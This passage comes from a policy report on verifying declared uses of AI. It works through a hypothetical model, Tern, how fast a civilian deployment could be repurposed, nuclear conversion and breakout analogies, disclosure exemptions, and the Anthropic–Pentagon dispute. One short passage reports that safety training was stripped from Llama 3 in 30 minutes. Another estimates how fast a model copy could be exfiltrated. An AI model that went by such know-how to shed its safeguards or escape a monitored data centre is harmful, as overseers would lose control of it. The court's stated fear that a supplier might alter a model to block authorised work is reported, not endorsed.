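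But both cases come from countries with a free press, so whistleblowers would probably tell Beijing more about American AI than they would tell Washington about Chinese AI.

Whistleblowers, like power meters, are better at exposing a large programme than a small one. A large programme has more people who could reveal it. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent with 300 people and 18 per cent with 20. The real chance for a small cell could be much lower, since its commander would choose people who were unlikely to talk.

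Inspectors could interview people who might never come forward on their own. An inspector could ask two officers separately what they had used Tern for on a particular day, and compare their answers with each other and with the log. Inventing a story would be harder if the log already recorded the time and length of each request. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help, but warn that states could abuse them.

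Interviews work badly when witnesses are afraid. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, even outside the country. Most of the scientists they approached over the next few months insisted on a witness or a tape recorder. Their reluctance was misleading as well as unhelpful, because Saddam had no active weapons programmes to hide by then. Interviewers can also ask about subjects outside the inspection, so a system that filters computer records would need a similar way to limit interviews, such as an agreed list of questions.

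Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared uses without the other state's consent. They could recruit an officer in a targeting cell, intercept the cell's messages or break into its network. A government also tends to trust its own spies more than a certificate from its rival's data centre.

But this evidence is hard to share. Baker and colleagues point out that it is harder for third parties to verify and that the methods are more adversarial than an agreed inspection. An agency may find nothing because it failed to look in the right place, or it may be deceived by what it finds. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi informant in Germany, known as Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up.

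## How fast could a declared civilian deployment be turned to another use?

A rival has to ask how quickly a declared use could change, as well as whether the declaration is true today. Even if a whistleblower tells it that the defence ministry has started choosing targets with Tern, the warning is of little use once the bombers have left.

Repurposing latency is the time from a decision to turn a declared deployment to another use until that use has effect. A declaration can reassure a rival only if

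repurposing latency > time to detect the change + time to confirm it + time to respond

A rival's response window is the time it has left after detecting the change, and it has to both confirm the change and respond within that window. If it can, it gets the early warning that Brundage asks for. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate declaration shows only how the AI is being used now.

The test is slightly harder to pass than it looks, because a rival can't observe the decision to repurpose a deployment, only the first visible step after it. Any preparation a state can do in secret shortens the time between that step and the completed change of use.

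### Nuclear conversion times

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this test for decades. The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) adds that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the same time, and sets goals that determine how often they visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
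|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are a compromise. In the first row, a state could remove plutonium metal the day after an inspection and finish the parts almost three weeks before the next one. The agency may also accept longer gaps between inspections in a country where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

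In estimating conversion times, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs, practised with dummy parts, and made and tested every non-nuclear component. The same pessimism makes sense for AI, because an army that wanted to switch Tern to targeting in a crisis would have written the instructions, collected the data and trained the officers long before.

American negotiators used a related measure for Iran called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach a prohibited or threatening result once it stops complying. In Iran's case the result was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which describes the framework agreed in April 2015, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and described a plan to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.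 Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them, all of the oldest type, and shrink its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, the deal never explicitly required a one-year breakout time. The figure followed from the limits, and it assumed that Iran would use its declared plants.

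A breakout time means little unless it specifies what is being produced. The Iranian figure covered only producing the uranium, and building a weapon would take longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. In May 2025, American military intelligence thought that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce the uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before the war that June, American agencies estimated that building a weapon would take nine months, as Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*. A government that needed three months to respond could have been alarmed or fairly calm, depending on which estimate it used.

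Lost breakout time also proved hard to recover. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, a year after the United States had withdrawn, and ended the deal's special monitoring in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. American officials later judged that a return to the limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Similarly, an army that has learned to plan strikes with a frontier model could do so again much faster, even if it had since stopped and declared only civilian uses.

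In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) apply breakout time to AI, for instance to secretly making chips or building a hidden data centre. They leave open how long breakout time would need to be. Repurposing a declared deployment should usually be quicker than either, since the building, chips and model are already there.

### How long each kind of switch takes

Hickey uses the term "convertibility" for how easily and quickly civilian AI can be turned into military AI. The work involved includes research on the military task, integrating the model with military hardware and older defence systems, and testing it in military conditions. Hickey argues that general-purpose models need less of this work than older, narrower AI. He does not estimate how long each step takes, but recent history gives a rough idea for several of them.

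**Giving a new user access** to a model that is already running can take minutes, because the user needs only an account. Setting up a model on a classified network takes much longer the first time. Microsoft reportedly spent 18 months preparing its isolated GPT-4 system for American intelligence agencies. Once the network exists, new users can join quickly. When the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, it offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. Tern's defence ministry already has its own network and its own copy of the model, so it would not face the initial delay.

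The parties to a contract can lift its ban on target selection as soon as they both sign a new one. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. Outsiders noticed so quickly because anyone could read the policy, but they would probably never see an amended contract with a defence ministry.

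A user who holds a copy of a model can quickly remove its trained refusals. In 2024 the researcher Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes, using one chip. Doing the same to a frontier model would require more chips and more care, but there is no obvious reason it would take months.

**Fine-tuning.** Suppose Tern took 10²⁶ operations to train and a large fine-tuning job takes 1 per cent of that. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, the defence ministry's share, equivalent to 2,000 chips, would finish the job in about two weeks. Most adaptations would be far smaller. Preparing the data could easily take longer than the computing, because a model trained on biased or unrepresentative strike reports will make bad recommendations.

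**Moving chips from customers to training.** Many data centres use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so operators can switch quickly between the two in software. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, said in 2025 that it served customers on all its machines during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. If Tern's developer diverted 20,000 of its 50,000 chips, training another model of Tern's size would still take about 145 days at the same speed. The 40,000 businesses would also notice slower service, which would give a rival public warning.

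No such delay applies if the army wants the chips for inference, because extra computing power for a model that already works is useful immediately.

**Fitting a model into weapons or command systems** is the slowest route, because the software has to work with particular sensors, radios and launchers, and officers have to learn new procedures. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, and analysts in the Middle East were using its software about eight months later. That was fast for a defence programme, and Maven only helped people interpret drone video. Software that steers a weapon would normally need much more testing.

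Approvals add time, but a government can waive them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use, but it lets the deputy secretary of defence waive those reviews if the military need is urgent. A rival estimating the delay should therefore count the time physically needed for testing and largely ignore the time needed for approvals, which could be waived in a crisis, when the rival most needs the delay.

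An army can also put a model to military use without integrating it into other systems. For example, an officer could type a question into Tern and read the answer aloud to a gunner. This would be clumsier than an integrated system, and probably slower in battle, but it could still produce a list of targets.

### Hickey's ratio of military to civilian gains

Hickey suggests using a conversion rate to describe how closely civilian and military AI are linked. If an x per cent improvement in civilian capabilities leads to a y per cent improvement in military capabilities, the rate is y/x. For example, if a new version of Tern makes office workers 20 per cent more productive and military planners 4 per cent more productive, the rate is 0.2. When the rate is close to 1, civilian advances improve military capabilities by almost the same percentage, so a rival has little reason to care which of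 the two uses a state has declared.

Hickey thought in 2024 that little civilian AI was carrying over to military use because models were not reliable enough for many military tasks, and armies would have to test them and retrain staff before using them widely. Another reason he gave was that today's AI companies earn most of their money from civilians. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, once received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the armed forces or NASA, so its products suited military needs from the start.

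The same obstacles reduce how much of a civilian deployment carries over to another use (the rate) and increase how long the switch takes (the latency). As models become more reliable and armies finish building their networks, a rival should expect the rate to rise and the latency to fall. The rate varies by task, so a single national figure would be misleading. It is probably close to 1 for translation and for finding flaws in software, and much lower for guiding a missile.

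### Would inference-only chips slow the switch?

A state could try to make its civilian deployment slower to convert to another use by serving customers on hardware that cannot train large models. Chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that connecting chips with low-capacity cables would therefore effectively limit them to inference, at least with the training methods of 2025.

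Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a link to the outside that would carry little more than text. They think operators could build this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables, but would not need to see any code. To convert the site, technicians would have to rewire it, which takes time and is easy to see on camera.

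Chips designed only for inference are a less certain safeguard. Scher and Thiergart consider them moderately feasible and estimate that they would take one to four years to develop, but warn that operators could adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. Barnett and Scher treat this as an open question for several current designs, including those from Groq, Cerebras and Amazon. Better methods for training over slow connections would also make the cable limits less effective.

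Even if the limits held, they would not prevent small jobs. At the speed assumed for Tern, one group of 128 chips could carry out 10²² operations in a little over two days, enough for a modest fine-tuning job. Inference-only hardware could add months to a secret attempt to train Tern's successor, but it would not delay a military that wanted to use Tern as it is to choose targets, because that is also inference.

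### An example with 81 days

Suppose a rival needs 81 days in total: 7 to detect a change in how Tern is used, 14 to confirm it and 60 to respond, perhaps by moving its missile launchers and replacing vulnerable equipment. These figures are assumptions, as are the latencies in the table, although Maven's eight months and the training calculation make two of them plausible.

| Change of use | Assumed latency | Response window | Result |
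|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting Tern into a command system | 270 days | 263 days | Enough, with 189 days to spare |
| Training a successor on 20,000 diverted chips | 145 days | 138 days | Enough, with 64 days to spare |
| Fine-tuning Tern to rank targets for officers | 30 days | 23 days | Too short by 51 days |
| A cyber operation from an existing account | 6 hours | None | The attack comes almost a week before detection |

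The same declaration can therefore reassure a rival about one danger but not another. Knowing that Tern was serving banks could somewhat reassure a rival that mainly fears AI in the other side's missile defences, but not one that mainly fears an attack on its power grid.

These figures also determine how often inspections are needed. Confirmation and response take 74 days, so the rival can allow 196 days for detecting the integration and 71 days for detecting the training run. Inspections every six months would be enough for the first and every ten weeks for the second. No inspection schedule works for fine-tuning, because the rival would be too late even if it detected the change at once. To respond in time, it would have to cut confirmation and response to less than 30 days. Protection against a cyber operation has to be in place beforehand, for instance through repaired software and spare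 equipment.

Assuming detection within seven days is generous for some of these changes. Sensors can flag undeclared training within seconds under test conditions, but they cannot detect that officers have switched from using a model for translation to using it for targeting. Hidden preparation would also leave a rival less time to respond. If an army completed the first seven months of a nine-month integration in a closed laboratory, and outsiders could notice only the final two months of field trials, the rival would have about 60 days but need 81.

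A state might also change the use gradually. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. The defence ministry could similarly let Tern summarise reports on enemy vehicles in March, sort them by importance in June and recommend which to attack in September. Each step would look minor, so the rival would have plenty of time to respond but no obvious point at which to start.

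### A growing stock of chips

Latency also shrinks when a state acquires more computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for an agreement in which two countries pause work on more capable AI. The follower starts the pause six months behind the leader. Both keep buying chips, and each country's computing power doubles every six months.

The gap between the leader's and the follower's models stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it. A secret programme that starts in the second year has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so the leader has less time to discover the programme and restart its own.

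Gan then asks when monitoring stops being worth its price. Let w be the leader's response window in months, which Gan sets equal to the follower's catch-up time, and let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in discoveries per month. The chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Two conditions have to hold:

- To deter cheating, m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. Gan's chosen values give ξ = 0.383.
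- To be worth paying for, m must be no more than each country's gain from cooperating divided by the cost of monitoring. Gan's values give 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

The two limits are equal when w = 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded inputs. When the window is shorter than this critical value, the burden of deterring the follower outweighs the value of the agreement.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (limit 0.056) | Can cooperation continue? |
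|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would be so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. The limit also falls, from month 18.9 to month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart after a discovery.

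Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so the dates are illustrative too. Nobody has measured how much governments value control of AI or what monitoring would cost. The model's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first.

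The standard for success is also low, because monitoring only has to make cheating a bad bet. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that does so would have only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme in time, which would hardly reassure a nervous government. To cut the chance of a successful surprise to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to expose about 0.19 programmes a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

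The model concerns pauses, in which others can catch up with a leader that has stopped developing AI. Nobody stops under a declaration of use, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose the defence ministry keeps to 4 per cent of Tern's computing while the total doubles every six months, as in Gan's example. Its declared share would stay the same, but its 2,000 chips would become 32,000 in two years. At the speed assumed earlier, the time they would need to train another model of Tern's size would fall from about four years to three months, and more efficient training would shorten it further.

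States could partly address this by declaring amounts of computing as well as percentages, and by recalculating how quickly a deployment could be turned to another use whenever those amounts change. Gan suggests that a long agreement might set a detection standard that tightens over time. A declaration could similarly require more frequent checks as the stock of chips grows.

### Ways to slow the switch

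Tern's declaration promises 90 days' notice and the rival needs 81, so a state that kept its promise would always leave enough time. A government planning a surprise would break the promise, but the lack of notice would make it easier for the rival to confirm the change of use. If this cut confirmation from 14 days to 2, the rival would need 69 days instead of 81.

Notice works best when it comes early. IAEA rules require a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, and Iran accepted early notification as part of the 2015 framework. An AI declaration could likewise require notice when a ministry approves a new military use, before testing begins.

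Physical separation can delay a switch to military use. Under the 2015 framework, Iran would keep its surplus centrifuges in IAEA-monitored storage and take them out only as replacements for operating centrifuges. A state could similarly keep civilian AI chips in buildings with no connection to military networks, and use cables that limit the chips to inference. Its military would then have to lay new lines or move the equipment, and inspectors could watch for both.

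Separating the model from the army is much harder. Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to stop a model from leaving a closely monitored data centre. Without it, someone could send out a one-terabyte copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Tern's defence ministry already has a copy at its own site. Keeping the civilian chips separate would slow any attempt to add them to the ministry's 2,000, but officers could still change how they use the chips they have.

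A third proposal is to require several parties to approve a change before it takes effect. The 2015 framework gave Iran a special channel for buying sensitive equipment, and the White House promised that purchases would be approved case by case. For AI, the protected hardware that Scher and Thiergart suggest for model tests could also control everyday use. It might block Tern's data centres from loading a newly fine-tuned version until the developer, a regulator and an outside auditor had all signed it.

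If all the signatories come from one country, its government can probably compel them in an emergency. If one comes from the rival state, the delay is much more believable, but few governments would let a foreign power veto changes to their software, even in commercial data centres. The delay might also hold up a security repair that has to go out the same day.

A delay might be easier to accept than a veto. The hardware could load a new version immediately if both sides approved it, and after ninety days if they did not. Urgent repairs would need a faster route, which both governments would have to define narrowly enough that an army could not use it to load a new targeting model. The hardware lock would also have to withstand tampering by its owner, and it would not restrict new requests to a version of Tern that both sides had already approved.

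## What national-security exemptions keep out of sight

Tern's imaginary declaration has a separate row for the defence ministry. A foreign government relying on existing disclosure laws wouldn't get that information, because nearly all of these laws exempt defence and intelligence, the uses it most wants to know about. The exemptions remove a duty to publish, but they don't stop a government from telling a rival more than the law requires.

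### What the laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act has one of the broadest exclusions. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army.

Because the exclusion covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as defence, the version of Tern that businesses buy would stay under the Act, while a separate copy that the defence ministry used only for defence would fall outside it. The Act also has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, so Tern's developer would still have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of its training data. Neither document would have to list its military customers.

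*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's highest court held that EU law still applied when a government ordered phone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies. It also says that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A foreign reader therefore can't be sure whether a surveillance system is missing from the public record because it doesn't exist or because a ministry classified it as national security.

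Other texts draw the line in different places.

| Text | Operative words | What a foreign government could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside its scope. Parties need not apply it to protecting their "national security interests". | How each party says it applies the convention to its public bodies and companies |
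| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers may redact what they publish to protect "the national security of the United States". Catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". | A model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use, and how the developer assesses severe risks |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, including the redactions. | Much the same as in California |
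| US federal inventories of AI uses | The 2020 order that created them leaves out "AI used in defense or national security systems". | What civilian agencies use AI for, one use at a time |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | They cover services offered "to the public" in mainland China. | The names of registered services and their providers |

Of these texts, the American inventories come closest to use-based transparency. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. A Chinese official could read how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to look for patients at risk of suicide, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list anything.

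SB 53 handles secrecy better than the others because a developer that redacts a document must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A rival would at least see that something was missing. But the law addresses severe risks, including some from internal deployment, and doesn't require developers to report what a particular ministry does with their models.

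China's generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they need no exemption for a model that an army runs for its own officers. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. It also publishes the main purpose of some registered algorithms, which is more than the US government publishes about commercial models. But an American official would find no military units on that list.

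### What is public anyway

Governments reveal a good deal about military AI when they buy it, ask legislators for money or try to impress an enemy. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon gave an expected completion date but did not say which command would use the prototypes, and "warfighting" could mean anything from planning fuel deliveries to choosing targets.

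The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Most of that would buy drones and other vehicles, so readers can learn little from it about frontier models. Strategies are more informative about how the military intends to use AI. In January 2026 the department published one whose leading projects included AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. An earlier strategy, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, would connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces and use AI to interpret the data. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A Russian or Chinese planner could read that in public sources, and might well find it worrying.

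Chinese sources are more limited, but they include procurement notices. CSET studied nearly 2,900 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the product arrived or worked, and the most secret units presumably do not publish tenders.

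A rival could probably use these traces to fill in the first column of Tern's table for the larger military users and guess at the second. It could not use them to fill in the third column, which gives the share of computing time, or to check the controls.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the best public evidence about how a military uses a frontier model came from a dispute between the military and its supplier. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) dates Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract to July 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks and had built custom models for national-security customers. Anthropic later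 listed military applications including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A declaration of use would contain roughly the same information, plus quantities.

Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over two uses that Anthropic's contract terms ruled out, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the court's account. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In early March he declared its Claude models a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days.

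One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to media reports that the company gave the court, it had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

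The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorised work. In August, a court in California had set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

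The Wikipedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* says that OpenAI rushed into a deal with the Pentagon without the constraints Anthropic had wanted, hours before the American war with Iran began. OpenAI maintained that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the excerpts it published allowed the model to be used for all lawful purposes, and barred it from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The security association ASIS points out that American limits on autonomous weapons are mostly Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress.

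Tern's declaration says that the contract forbids choosing targets, but a developer has no such clause to declare if the defence ministry insists on "any lawful use". The state would then have to make the promise itself. That would be better in one respect, since a rival cares about the state's intentions and a company can't bind its government. But a supplier whose contract sets limits also has a reason to ask what the customer is doing, as the Anthropic executive apparently did. After this ruling, other suppliers may ask less. The dissenting judge warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

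The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break to avoid the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each major contractor. Even the Pentagon might therefore find it hard to compile a complete list of one model's military uses, and it may not have one to give a rival that demanded it.

### Code-breaking in a civilian laboratory

The cryptography case of December 2026 shows that an alarming use of AI can occur entirely outside the defence ministry. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers had discovered, in their own tests of unreleased models, that some cryptographic methods in wide use online are weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical, and they do not extend to the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies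 told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods or exact timelines.

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency had already urged a faster move to the newer standards on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA issued two notices that day. In its own, it called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

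Most of the story had stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces it to private talks that began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but sources told Reuters that all three had, Anthropic in October and Google in November (carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

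Tern's table would list this work under "developer's own researchers: designing and testing the next model". That row would have been true all year, and Beijing would have learned nothing from it. A more specific entry, such as "testing whether the next model can break widely used codes", would have been accurate but frightening, and every intelligence service would have learned from it where to look.

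Civilian and intelligence purposes are also unusually hard to separate here. The companies say they test for such weaknesses so that defenders can act early, but a spy agency could use the same findings to read other people's messages. The request to pause might reassure a rival, since an agency that wanted to eavesdrop would be unlikely to want the work to stop. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to control the discoveries rather than suppress them. According to VandeHei, one fear among American intelligence officials was that China would steal the work, and Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering security clearances for the researchers and a first look at any significant finding.

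The public warning was useful to rivals, because Chinese banks can switch to stronger encryption as easily as American ones. But the companies did not say whether the mathematics of elliptic curves was affected, an omission The Rupture Brief noted in connection with bitcoin. Rivals would most like to know this, because China's own SM2 standard relies on elliptic curves.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. A declaration of use could disclose these reviews, among other controls. Evidence that an agency stops dangerous releases might reassure a rival somewhat, but the secrecy that hides the uses also hides this evidence.

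### The case for exemptions

Governments defend these exemptions mostly with arguments about who should regulate an army, and only partly with arguments about secrecy. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the EU's justification that, under its founding treaties, national security is each member state's responsibility and public international law is the more appropriate framework for military activity. ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, quotes an earlier draft that applied this reasoning to AI used in lethal force and other military activities.

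There are good reasons for these exemptions. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, which requires a maker to reduce the danger its product poses to people. That requirement makes no sense for a missile. The laws of war set different tests, such as whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians. California, meanwhile, should not be supervising the federal government's wars.

The case for secrecy is stronger for commercial models than for most military equipment. An enemy that learns the defence ministry uses Tern to rank reports of vehicle movements can buy access to the same model through a front company, feed it invented reports and find out which kinds of decoy it overlooks. An enemy that learns which fighter a country flies usually can't buy one to practise on. Publication would also harm an open country more than a closed one if courts and newspapers made the open country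 comply and nothing made the closed one do so.

These arguments are convincing reasons to withhold details, but much less convincing reasons to withhold the existence and scale of military AI use. The Pentagon advertised that it was giving Gemini to three million staff, so it can't think every fact about military AI is dangerous. The exemptions also cover whole institutions and purposes, so using AI to order spare parts gets the same protection as using it to choose targets. States report the aims, funding, sites and staff of their biological defence programmes every year under the Biological Weapons Convention, and armies have accepted this. International law, which the EU offers as the better framework, seldom obliges a state to tell its rivals what its weapons do. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined but the United States never ratified, requires members to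 review whether new weapons are lawful but not to publish the reviews.

### Telling a rival what the public cannot see

Governments can still confidentially share information that is exempt from publication. Under their last strategic arms treaty, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about missiles, bombers and bases, but published little more than totals. Such exchanges can continue even when relations are very bad. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. They suggest that governments could also test models jointly in private.

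For AI, a confidential annex to Tern's declaration might list the exempt users by broad category. A rival can check a missile-launch notification against its own radar, but it would have no similar way to check the annex against the requests Tern receives. The exchange would also leave legislators knowing less about their own army than a foreign government does, and some would leak or object.

A more modest option is to publish the size of the exempt part without its contents. Tern's table would show 96 per cent of computing time by user, and a last line reading "exempt uses, 4 per cent". An enemy could not use that figure to build a decoy. But if the exempt share rose to 12 per cent in a year, from about 2,000 chips to 6,000, the rival would know to ask why. This works only where the state accounts for all the chips, and it would miss an intelligence agency that ran its own model in its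 own building.

### Saying what AI is not used for

A state can also declare a use it has ruled out without revealing anything about the uses it has kept. Nuclear launch decisions are the best-developed example. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders made a narrower joint statement in 2024. That December, Congress wrote into the defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

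The three-power promise covers "informing" decisions as well as executing them, so it partly covers the warning systems a president relies on to learn whether missiles are coming. It requires human involvement but does not ban AI from those systems. The published American plan to connect nuclear command with AI-assisted networks could be compatible with all these promises or could gradually make them meaningless, and outsiders can't tell which from the texts.

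Inspectors also couldn't easily check how a state uses AI, because they have no equivalent of the sensors that identified banned missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. A promise not to use AI for a particular purpose is therefore only about as credible as the state's interest in keeping it. That interest is fairly strong for nuclear launches, because neither side would want a software error to start a war, but it is weak for cyber operations.

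Publishing review procedures reveals more than a promise would, but less than disclosing the decisions themselves. In 2017 the White House released the rules by which American agencies decide whether to report a newly found software flaw to its maker or keep it for spying. The rules list the agencies that take part and the considerations they weigh. The government does not reveal which flaws it keeps, but it occasionally releases figures. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review, and the government reported disclosing 39 in 2023.

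A similar procedure for weaknesses that AI finds in cryptography would have helped in December. If Washington had already published who decides, on what grounds and how soon it warns foreign users, Beijing would have had more than rumours to go on when interpreting the NSA's proposed first look. It would still have had to take Washington's word that officials followed the procedure. The 91 per cent figure also offers limited reassurance, since the remaining 9 per cent might include the most useful flaws.

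### Who has signed the declarations on military AI

Several groups of states have signed voluntary declarations on military AI. The main ones came from the United States and from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague.

| Declaration | States | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| American-led Political Declaration, launched in 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
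| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 at the summit | No | No |

Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea signed in A Coruña, so the shorter list of signatories still includes serious military powers. The vaguest of the four texts was the only one that both the United States and China accepted, and Russia signed none of them.

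The Political Declaration has the most demanding written terms. Its members should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, define those uses clearly, test the systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They also agree to publicise their commitment and release appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate. No member has to name a system, supplier or unit, so a state could meet every term without telling its rival anything new about how its army uses AI.

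China's record suggests that the forum matters as well as the wording. China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but two months later Xi agreed to a similar principle with Biden alone. He may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the concession where he could get something in return. Either way, an exchange of declarations about military use between China and the United States looks more promising than another multilateral declaration, at least while neither government has signed the latest one.

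## Disclosing the use of frontier models to speed up AI research

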